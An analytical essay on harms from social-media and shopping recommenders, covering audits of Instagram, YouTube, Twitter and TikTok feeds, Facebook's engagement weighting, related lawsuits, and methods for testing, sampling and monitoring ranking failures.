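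Two widely reported tests of Instagram appeared in November 2026. In one, the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, opened an account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the videos that Instagram suggested. The first was an AI-generated video that appeared to show Jews worshipping the Antichrist, according to the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). In less than an hour, antisemitic material filled nearly the whole feed. Harrison Dupré's *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026), written for the news site Futurism, reported that more than half of this material came from verified accounts.

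Meta replied that the guide contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". It said it had not removed any protections specific to antisemitism, and that the prevalence of hateful content on its platforms had stayed steady since 2025.

Harrison Dupré then ran her own test, which she describes in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026). She searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", tapped on some of the results and scrolled through several accounts that shared antisemitic posts, but did not like or follow anything. Conspiracy theories about Jews appeared in her main feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, almost all the results were bigoted and conspiratorial posts, whereas the first results had also included travel videos and celebrations of Jewish culture.

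Meta objected that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". The objection has some force because Harrison Dupré's searches were neutral but she then repeatedly visited antisemitic accounts, which a ranker could reasonably treat as a sign of interest. A new account also has no other history to dilute those visits. Neither test can show how many ordinary users have such a feed.

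But the objection doesn't explain the first search results, which appeared before the accounts had any such history. It also barely covers curious newcomers. A pupil who searches for "synagogue" for a school project and opens a shocking video to see what it is would behave much like the test account. A few feeds could also be very bad even if the average stays steady.

Another study partly answered Meta. JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says* reports that the Combat Antisemitism Movement created accounts that engaged only with mainstream self-improvement content. These accounts also began to receive antisemitic conspiracy theories, but over several days rather than within an hour. This is better evidence that users can be shown such material without looking for it, though the study included only two case studies, as Pierre notes in *Instagram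 Directs Health and Fitness Enthusiasts to Nazi Content, New Study Says*.

A change in moderation policy is another possible cause, besides the loop. The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop demoting posts that its systems only suspected of breaking the rules. If that account is right, a user's early taps would have led to milder material under the old policy, even with the same loop. To separate these causes, an auditor would need matched accounts that watch different things and, ideally, results from before the policy change.

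### Eating disorder videos on YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, has repeated a test over time. In July 2026 it published results from simulated accounts of 13-year-old girls in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report, describes the British test. The researchers watched ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image, then examined the next 100 videos that YouTube's "Up Next" list suggested.

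One in ten of these suggestions contained harmful eating disorder content, compared with one in four in 2024. One video promoted a diet of 170 calories a day. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) gives CCDH's headline figures as one in nine in 2026 and one in three in 2024.

With 100 recommendations each year, a fall from 25 to 10 would be unlikely by chance if the videos were independent of each other. They probably weren't independent, because one starting video can bring up a cluster of similar ones. The count also depends on what the researchers call harmful. CBS News reported that in the 2024 study, CCDH judged almost 70% of the recommended videos likely to cause or worsen anxieties, about twice as many as it classed as harmful eating disorder content.

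CCDH's Alexandra Johnson took the improvement as a sign that regulation works, since Britain's Online Safety Act had begun to require protections for children in July 2025. She may be right, but the American profile produced similar results, and the British law does not apply in the United States. YouTube may have made the same change in every country. Gutelle (2026) reports in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* that YouTube had also begun to tackle such videos before the 2024 study, partly by ranking them lower.

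Girls who still receive such videos remained in danger despite demotion, and other protections were patchy. In the British test, none of the harmful recommendations came with the panel that directs viewers to support services, although the panel appeared on some less dangerous videos. Google, YouTube's owner, said it prohibits content that encourages eating disorders but allows people to share recovery stories. It removed the videos CCDH had identified.

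Like the Instagram tests, this one measures how a system responds to someone who has already shown an interest. The profile had watched ten such videos, so the one-in-ten figure does not apply to teenage girls in general. The figure also does not show how much those ten videos changed the recommendations. Measuring that would require a second profile that had watched something else.

### How much users choose for themselves

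Studies of real viewing records tend to find less cause for alarm than audits using test accounts. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work on political videos. Audits found that blindly following YouTube's recommendations led to ideologically biased videos, but studies of panels of real users found no average increase in radical viewing over time. The panel studies also found that people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to seek similar material elsewhere.

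Neither method isolates what the recommender causes. Viewing records show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, and test accounts provide no real person's choices for comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore combined the two. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected the viewing histories of 125 people, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos. Four automated accounts then watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had identical information about all four.

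For the next 60 videos, one account continued with what the person had really watched. The other three took the top "up next" suggestion, a random suggestion from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by how partisan its channel was and calculated:

**preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos**

The average result was positive for all three rules, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have shown them. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, so the recommender was a moderating influence on those heavy viewers.

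In another experiment, accounts with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. They stayed longer on the homepage, especially for accounts that had watched more far-right videos. These results are hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that traps people regardless of what they watch next.

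Studies of other services have found similar results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes an audit of Twitter's follow suggestions in which test accounts that ignored the suggestions developed more uniform networks than accounts that used them.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that recommenders routinely turn moderate viewers into extremists, at least for political videos on YouTube after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence about other feeds. The YouTube experiment used desktop viewing records, and its most extreme group contained only 17 histories. An account that picks suggestions at random also behaves differently from a person who looks through 15 of them and always opens the most sensational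 one.

The "preference" in the formula is not purely the person's own. The people in the panel had used YouTube for months or years, and its suggestions had presumably helped form the habits that the researchers counted as preferences. The experiment can measure what happens over the next 60 videos, but it can't remove the influence of earlier recommendations.

Audit results can also go out of date, because platforms change constantly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits. The work took about nine person-months over five months, and the results differed significantly from those of the original studies three years earlier. The replication also found that TikTok may not have counted some of the test accounts' deliberate actions, and that following an account on the website did not seem to work even for real users. An auditor unaware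 of this could conclude that TikTok's recommender ignores follows, when the platform had never registered them.

Much of the dispute comes from treating different questions as one. The Instagram tests concern how extreme a feed can become after a few signals of interest, while the YouTube experiment concerns whether recommendations are more extreme than what the person would have chosen alone. A recommender can fill a feed with extreme material within an hour and still, on average, recommend more moderate material than its most committed users would choose themselves.

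A feed may be unsafe even when a person's own choices explain it. Jazmin Kaur, who developed anorexia at 13, told the BBC that she started looking at fitness content because she wanted to be healthier, and that most of what she later saw online made her illness worse. For someone in that position, a ranker that accurately predicts the next video she will watch does harm. A sidebar that stops recommending a topic after she watches 30 videos on other topics helps only if she is well enough to watch them.

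## Harm from a ranking objective that works as built

More accurate predictions don't help when the operator has chosen the wrong thing to predict. A ranking objective has to use actions that a server can record, such as clicks, comments and watch time. Most operators want something harder to record, such as whether people are glad afterwards that they saw a post. Engagement is a measurable proxy for this. A ranker can maximise the proxy with no errors in its code or data and still produce a feed that neither the operator nor the users want.

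*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a gap between revealed preferences, which a platform infers from engagement, and stated preferences, which people give when asked. Platforms record many more clicks than survey answers, so clicks dominate the ranking.

### How one weight changes the order

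Suppose two posts compete for the top place in a feed. One explains how to keep a water pipe from freezing, and the other is an angry post about the local council. The operator counts a like as 1 and must decide how much to count a comment. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 | Viewers glad they saw it |
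|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pipe guide | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Angry post about the council | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 20% |

With a comment weight of 5, the guide scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.35 and ranks above the angry post. With a weight of 30, the angry post scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.30, more than twice as much as the guide. The two posts swap places at a weight of about 6.7.

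If the predictions are correct, the higher weight works as the operator intended. The top post now gets 40 comments per 1,000 views instead of 10. But the formula leaves out the last column of the table, so the ranker doesn't account for the fall from 60% to 20%, and a better prediction model would only find angry posts more reliably.

A proxy can also look sound across a whole catalogue and fail at the top of the feed. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 candidate posts by the share of viewers who comment. On 980 ordinary posts, the comments are friendly and come from at most 3% of viewers. The other 20 posts are quarrels, and at least 4% of viewers comment on each. Comments are a sign of friendly conversation on 98% of the posts, but a feed of the top 35 would include all 20 quarrels, or 57% of the feed.

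### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He also said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

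Hagey and Horwitz report another of the company's reasons in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline never worked out its cause.

Facebook measured the success of the change with a point system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and arranged the News Feed to encourage as many of these interactions as possible:

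| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

One significant comment was worth as many points as 30 likes. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The published figures do not include separate values for congratulatory and insulting comments.

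The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent on the platform fell as predicted. One memo also reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful.

The warnings began the same summer, when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

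Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80% because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The harm therefore came from posts that people wrote to suit the formula as well as from the reordering of existing ones. *Incidente 164*, the Spanish version of the AI Incident Database's record of the case, lists content creators as well as users among those allegedly harmed.

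Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tactics. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that ranking was not the source of the world's divisions and that some had been growing for decades. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the narrower finding by Facebook's own data scientists that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

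They traced much of the problem to reshares. One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Suppose a comment is worth 30 points and each viewer has a 2% chance of commenting, which adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points to the post's score. If the viewer also has a 2% chance of resharing the post to 100 people, that adds two expected views and 2 × 0.02 × 30 = 1.2 points. In this invented case, the post gets twice as much credit for possible comments from people further along the chain as for a possible comment from the viewer.

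Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

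In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president responsible for News Feed ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also argued that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content, and said Facebook had a team to find and reduce these effects.

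### Products that are dangerous together

Online shops that use purchases as the proxy have a similar problem. In 2017 the British programme Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" lists had grouped products that could be combined to make explosives. Each product was legal and had ordinary uses.

The "bought together" method in the first section compares an item's share of the orders that contain a given product with its share of all orders. This comparison favours rare, specialised sets of products. Suppose a shop has a million orders, of which 40 contain product A, 50 contain product B and ten contain both. B appears in 25% of A's orders but only 0.005% of all orders, so it is 5,000 times as common beside A as it is overall. The memory card in the earlier example was only 15 times as common beside the camera. Many shops require a minimum number of joint orders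 before they use such a ratio, but products for a hobby with a few hundred followers can still reach that minimum.

The ratio is correct, and it is useful for most sets because people who buy two specialised things together usually have a good reason. But an order log records only what people bought, so the same ten orders could come from school laboratories, hobbyists or someone planning an attack. A harmful use may leave no trace in the shop's data, and even an accident at home would probably appear as a bad review at most.

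Checking products one at a time doesn't help either, because the danger comes from combining them. If A, B and C each have a harm grade of 0, any score that adds up the grades also gives the set a 0. The list can also suggest the set in steps, with B shown to someone viewing A and then C to someone with A and B in the basket. If people follow the suggestions, the additional orders containing these products together strengthen the link between them.

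A catalogue of a million products has about 500 billion pairs and far more sets of three, too many for anyone to review. It is more practical to assign each product to a hazard class and write rules about which classes the shop must never suggest together. Fifty classes make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, which specialists could review, especially since most would be plainly harmless.

Such rules would block some useful suggestions and fail for any misclassified product. They wouldn't stop a determined buyer from searching for each item, but they would stop the shop from assembling the set for people who had not thought of it, including those who might mix two household products by accident.

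### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what 806 American Twitter users would see with and without engagement ranking, a comparison that the Facebook documents don't allow for ordinary Facebook users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing them in their original feeds.

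The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would put the average tweet chosen by the algorithm above about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Rating by users | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

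The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they lowered readers' opinion of their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. So for political tweets, the ranking raised engagement while selecting posts that users said they wanted less. The algorithm also made people slightly happier, and across all subjects they marginally preferred the tweets it selected, so engagement was still a partly useful proxy for what users wanted.

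Milli and colleagues then tried a different objective, re-sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not narrow in this way.

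The audit covered one point in time and a group of paid volunteers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It also compared the algorithm with accounts that people already followed, some of which they may have found through the algorithm.

### Whether different rankings change attitudes

A feed can become angrier without changing its users' politics. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested four changes on Facebook and Instagram: a chronological feed, fewer reshares, fewer posts from like-minded sources, and no political advertisements. Each experiment had more than 20,000 participants on each platform it covered. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, even though the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

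These null results are good evidence that switching off engagement ranking for up to three months does little to the average adult's political attitudes, but weaker evidence that the ranking never had an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and compared the results by which feed people had used before.

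Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted an overall index of political views 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Among the 3,759 who had already used the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect, although this group was three times as large. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party).

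Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and that they kept following them after it was turned off. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. This lasting effect could explain why the 2020 experiments found nothing, since nearly all their participants had already used an algorithmic feed for years. But X and Facebook may also differ in content and in what their owners want, and people who had chosen a chronological feed may respond differently from others.

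In 2025 Piccardi and co-authors reported a ten-day experiment in which a browser extension reordered the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Moving these posts down improved participants' ratings of the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test so far, which they organised. They used a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the normal ranking. The others each got one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts that both parties would value, moving insults down, or adding news from reliable sources.

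Together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is tiny for any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

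With the less divisive ranking, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Such a ranking may therefore lose a platform little engagement. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers could not observe what would happen if every user's feed changed. That change would give creators a reason to write different posts, which might make the effects larger. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

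Engagement ranking clearly changes what people see, but its measured effects on attitudes are mostly small. Most lawsuits over feed design instead concern severe harm to a few people.

### Claims of defective design in US courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman avoided this protection by suing over the design of Instagram and YouTube rather than over users' posts. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino" and blamed infinite scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters.

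On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn of the risks.

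According to Good Morning America, Google replied that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site. Meta's objection matters more for ranking. Meta argued that Section 230 should apply because the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. The companies challenged it again in July, according to So (2026) in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*.

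No appeals court has settled Meta's point. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that on 10 August the federal Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 similar lawsuits continue only because the companies had appealed too early. The court held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court did not decide whether the defence covers claims about design.

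Meta settled the largest case before a jury decided it. On 26 August it agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to end claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed addictive features and hidden them from the public. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta accepted for children, including a daily time limit, no notifications during school hours, and controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm. Most of these changes restrict when and how long children use the apps, or what they may see, without specifying what the ranker maximises for everything else.

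In a New Mexico case that was less about feeds, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. A judge later added a $567 million fund for young people's mental health.

California's SB 976 regulates the ranking more directly. It requires parental consent before a service shows a child an "addictive feed", a term that covers almost any personalised recommendation, and limits such feeds to an hour a day by default. In August a federal judge refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Masnick (2026) objects in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*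 that it makes little sense to protect a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

The Twitter audit suggests that a personalised ranking contains the company's judgments as well as information about the user, so "mirror" is a poor description of it. Users said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the algorithm showed them, and the company, not its users, chose to give a reply more weight than a like. These findings don't settle the constitutional question.

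In November, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered a less direct harm. Survivors and relatives of the victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022 argued that addictive, extreme feeds had helped to radicalise the gunman. Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the court dismissed the claims by four votes to three. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, holding that the killings were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" between the platforms' design and the deaths.

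The ruling leaves room for other plaintiffs. Goldman (2026) points out in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority limited it to cases in which the design harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She had little doubt that a plaintiff could show a sufficient link between such design and young users' mental health. But she noted that the families' claims depended partly on the racist content the platforms had made available.

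That last point makes a ranking formula harder to challenge than endless scroll. A plaintiff can argue that endless scroll is harmful whatever the posts contain, whereas a ranker does harm by choosing particular posts, which other people wrote. The Los Angeles verdict supports claims about features that keep people watching, but it doesn't establish that a weight of 30 on comments is a defect.

### When a side effect becomes a choice

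Facebook's documents help date the change from unforeseen to tolerated harm (see the second section). In January 2018 Zuckerberg publicly predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and nothing in the published documents shows that he expected more anger. By April 2019 staff had user surveys, complaints from publishers and political parties, and a proposal to limit reshares. But a company can know about a problem for some time before it has a working fix.

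By the spring of 2020, Facebook had reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, so it knew that the change was feasible and helped to limit false content. That spring, Zuckerberg declined to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce MSI. From then on, the remaining effect on those subjects is better described as a decision than as a malfunction.

This judgment is open to question because it depends on one employee's account of a meeting, and because Zuckerberg did agree to consider tests. Reshares also spread flood warnings and appeals for missing people, so a company can reasonably hesitate to weaken reshares everywhere over a problem it has measured in two categories. Still, more than a year passed before Facebook announced wider tests for political content, and by then it had accepted the argument about sensitive subjects that its staff had been making since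 2018.

The same reasoning applies to a shop whose software groups products into a dangerous set. The first time this happens, the shop may have had no warning. If the set is still on the page a month after someone reports it, the shop has chosen either to leave it there or not to employ anyone to read the reports.

Judging operators only by what they knew would reward those that avoid finding out. Facebook's case is unusually clear because its staff surveyed users, studied the results and wrote down their objections. A company that made the same ranking change without asking anyone about it would have left almost no evidence that it had a choice.

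## How ranking failures are tested for, detected and reported

What an operator knows about harm in its feed depends on what it measures. Engineers usually test a change to a ranker on stored data, then on real users, and keep monitoring it after release. A lost safety label, a disguised video and a badly chosen weight show up at different stages, and some failures go undetected at every stage.

### Tests before release

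Replaying old requests takes fewer resources than any other check. Engineers take a log of perhaps a million requests, have the old and new rankers order the same candidates, and compare the lists. They can calculate NDCG for each ranker and count how many posts with a safety label reach the top ten. If someone has deleted the safety multiplier by mistake, that count jumps in the replay, before any user sees the new ranking.

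A replay can't reveal faults that arise only in live operation. If every label in the log arrived on time, the test doesn't show what the ranker does when the label service fails. The log also has no reactions to posts that the old ranker never showed. If engineers judge the new ranker by how well it predicts clicks, an objective that rewards outrage will pass, because people click on posts that provoke outrage.

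Tests with altered inputs fill some of these gaps. Engineers delete a safety label, send an empty block list, shuffle the candidates or mirror a banned video, and see how the output changes. They rarely know the correct order for a feed, so they check rules that should hold for any feed, such as "removing a safety label must never move a post up". Software can test that rule on millions of posts without human grading, and the test would catch a demotion factor that defaults to 1.

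These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of. A ranker that depends on 20 services has about a million combinations of working and failed services. Testing each single failure and each pair takes only 210 runs, but those runs would miss a fault that needs three failures at once. Tests that alter the ranker's inputs also reveal little about whether its objective is a bad one.

### Release to a small share of users

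Engineers can next run the new ranker on live requests without displaying its results. This exposes slow services and features whose live values differ from those in training. They then show the new ranking to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and compare them with users who still get the old one. Keeping the share small limits how many people a serious failure affects.

A small release is good at catching large, common effects, such as a feed that loads slowly or fills with duplicates, but much worse at detecting effects that develop over time. A feedback loop may take months to narrow someone's feed, and a 1% test gives creators little reason to change what they post.

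Operators often decide whether to launch a change by its effect on average engagement, and a harmful change can easily pass that test. In a test group of a million people who spend 30 minutes a day in the app, a new ranking might add 0.3 minutes for 999,000 of them and fill the feeds of the other 1,000 with distressing videos. Even if all 1,000 deleted the app, the average would rise by 0.27 minutes. If they instead watched for an extra hour a day, it would rise by 0.36 minutes, so the harm would make the change look better.

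Operators usually address this by tracking safety metrics alongside engagement and setting limits on them before the test starts. One metric is the number of people who receive more than ten flagged videos in a day. In the example, that number could jump from near zero to 1,000 while the average barely moved. This metric works only if the operator's software recognises the videos as distressing. A test may also find no significant increase in harm because it was too small to detect one.

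### How much a clean sample can prove

For harm that software doesn't recognise, the operator has to ask people to check a sample. If a fraction r of all exposures is bad and reviewers check n exposures at random, the chance that they find none is:

**(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)**

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Reviewers who find no bad case in n exposures can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies this rule to a service with 10 billion exposures a day.

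| Exposures checked, none bad | Rate is below about | Bad exposures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

Checking 300,000 exposures at ten seconds each takes more than 800 hours, and even if reviewers find no bad exposures, the service could still be producing as many as 100,000 a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but reviewers can't establish that from the sample. To rule out more than one bad exposure a day, they would have to check three full days of the service's traffic.

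The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 1 in 50,000, or 200,000 bad exposures a day. It also assumes that the exposures are independent, which they aren't if harm is concentrated in a few feeds. If the 300,000 exposures come from 3,000 people with 100 each, the sample may show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people have a harmful feed. Among 100 million users, there could still be up to 100,000 such feeds.

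Comparing two rankers takes even more checking. A change might double the rate of bad exposures from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Reviewers who check 300,000 exposures from each ranker should then expect to find about three bad cases from the old ranker and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, they would need to check roughly 2.4 million exposures from each.

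The same comparison is easy with software that recognises the bad posts. A 1% release on this service produces 100 million exposures a day, so the software would count about 2,000 exposures to bad posts instead of 1,000. Large platforms have more than enough traffic to detect rare harm, but they often lack a reliable way to recognise it.

Reviewers can find more failures with the same effort by checking the riskiest material more heavily. If a classifier picks out the most suspicious 1% of exposures and reviewers find nothing bad in a sample of 300,000 of them, that 1% contains fewer than about 1,000 bad exposures a day. But the sample gives no information about the other 99%, where the disguised videos are likely to be.

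### Comparison groups kept on the old system

After fully releasing a new system, operators often keep a small group of users on the old one for months. Comparing the two groups can reveal slow effects that a short test misses, such as feeds narrowing or users gradually leaving. The comparison can't detect harm that both systems cause equally, and it understates harm that comes from creators changing what they post, because both groups see the new posts.

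Withholding a change from a group of users to measure its effect is hardest to justify when the change is a safety measure. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, about a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to the document, TikTok withheld the change from 10% of its US users, or 15 million people, to measure engagement.

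The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. According to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, TikTok found in an internal review that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the two weeks before his death. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and 10% broke the company's rules on suicide and self-harm. According to the review, the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design". In August 2026 two US senators accused TikTok of having "knowingly withheld a critical safety measure".

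One case can't show whether the safeguard would have changed what happened. The 10% figure also suggests a separate detection failure, since about 750 of the videos should not have been on the platform at all.

TikTok needed a comparison to learn whether its safeguard worked, but probably not one this large. A test with about 150,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% in the share of people whose feeds concentrate on one distressing subject. That group size is a hundredth of 15 million. An operator can also leave out children, keep the test short and end it once the benefit is clear. Groups of many millions are mainly useful for measuring very small effects, such as a change of a fraction of a per cent in time spent.

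### Alarms, user reports and rollback

After a new ranking reaches all users, software can count how often the feed shows posts the operator has already flagged, and alert an engineer if the count is unusual. This is the most direct way to detect that the ranking is failing to demote those posts. News events and weekends also affect the count, so engineers compare it with the same hour in earlier weeks.

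A worldwide total can hide a failure in one country. If exposures of flagged posts double in a country with 1% of the traffic, the total rises by only about 1%. Separate alarms for each country and type of harm would catch this, but 50 countries and ten types of harm require 500 alarms. If each alarm gives a false warning on one day in a thousand, engineers will get a false warning every two days on average and may start to ignore the alarms.

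The alarm also needs its own source of labels. If it uses the same label service as the ranker and that service fails, the count of flagged exposures drops to zero, and the feed looks safe even though it has lost its protection. Engineers can avoid this by looking up the labels again later and by treating a sudden fall in the count as seriously as a rise. This kind of alarm cannot catch a disguised video that nobody has flagged.

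User reports can catch such videos, because people recognise things that classifiers miss. But a toddler won't report a meaningless cartoon, and someone with an eating disorder may not want to report a diet video. Most people who dislike a post scroll on. Even if a sample contains no bad posts, users could still be exposed to them 100,000 times a day. If one viewer in 1,000 reports a bad post, those exposures would produce only 100 reports a day.

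When a check finds a failure, the quickest response is usually a rollback, which restores the previous version of the software. This works well if a recent release introduced the fault. It would have done little for Facebook's demotion failure, which began two years before anyone noticed its effects. A rollback also can't repair a label service that another team runs, or stop an attacker whose method also worked on the old version.

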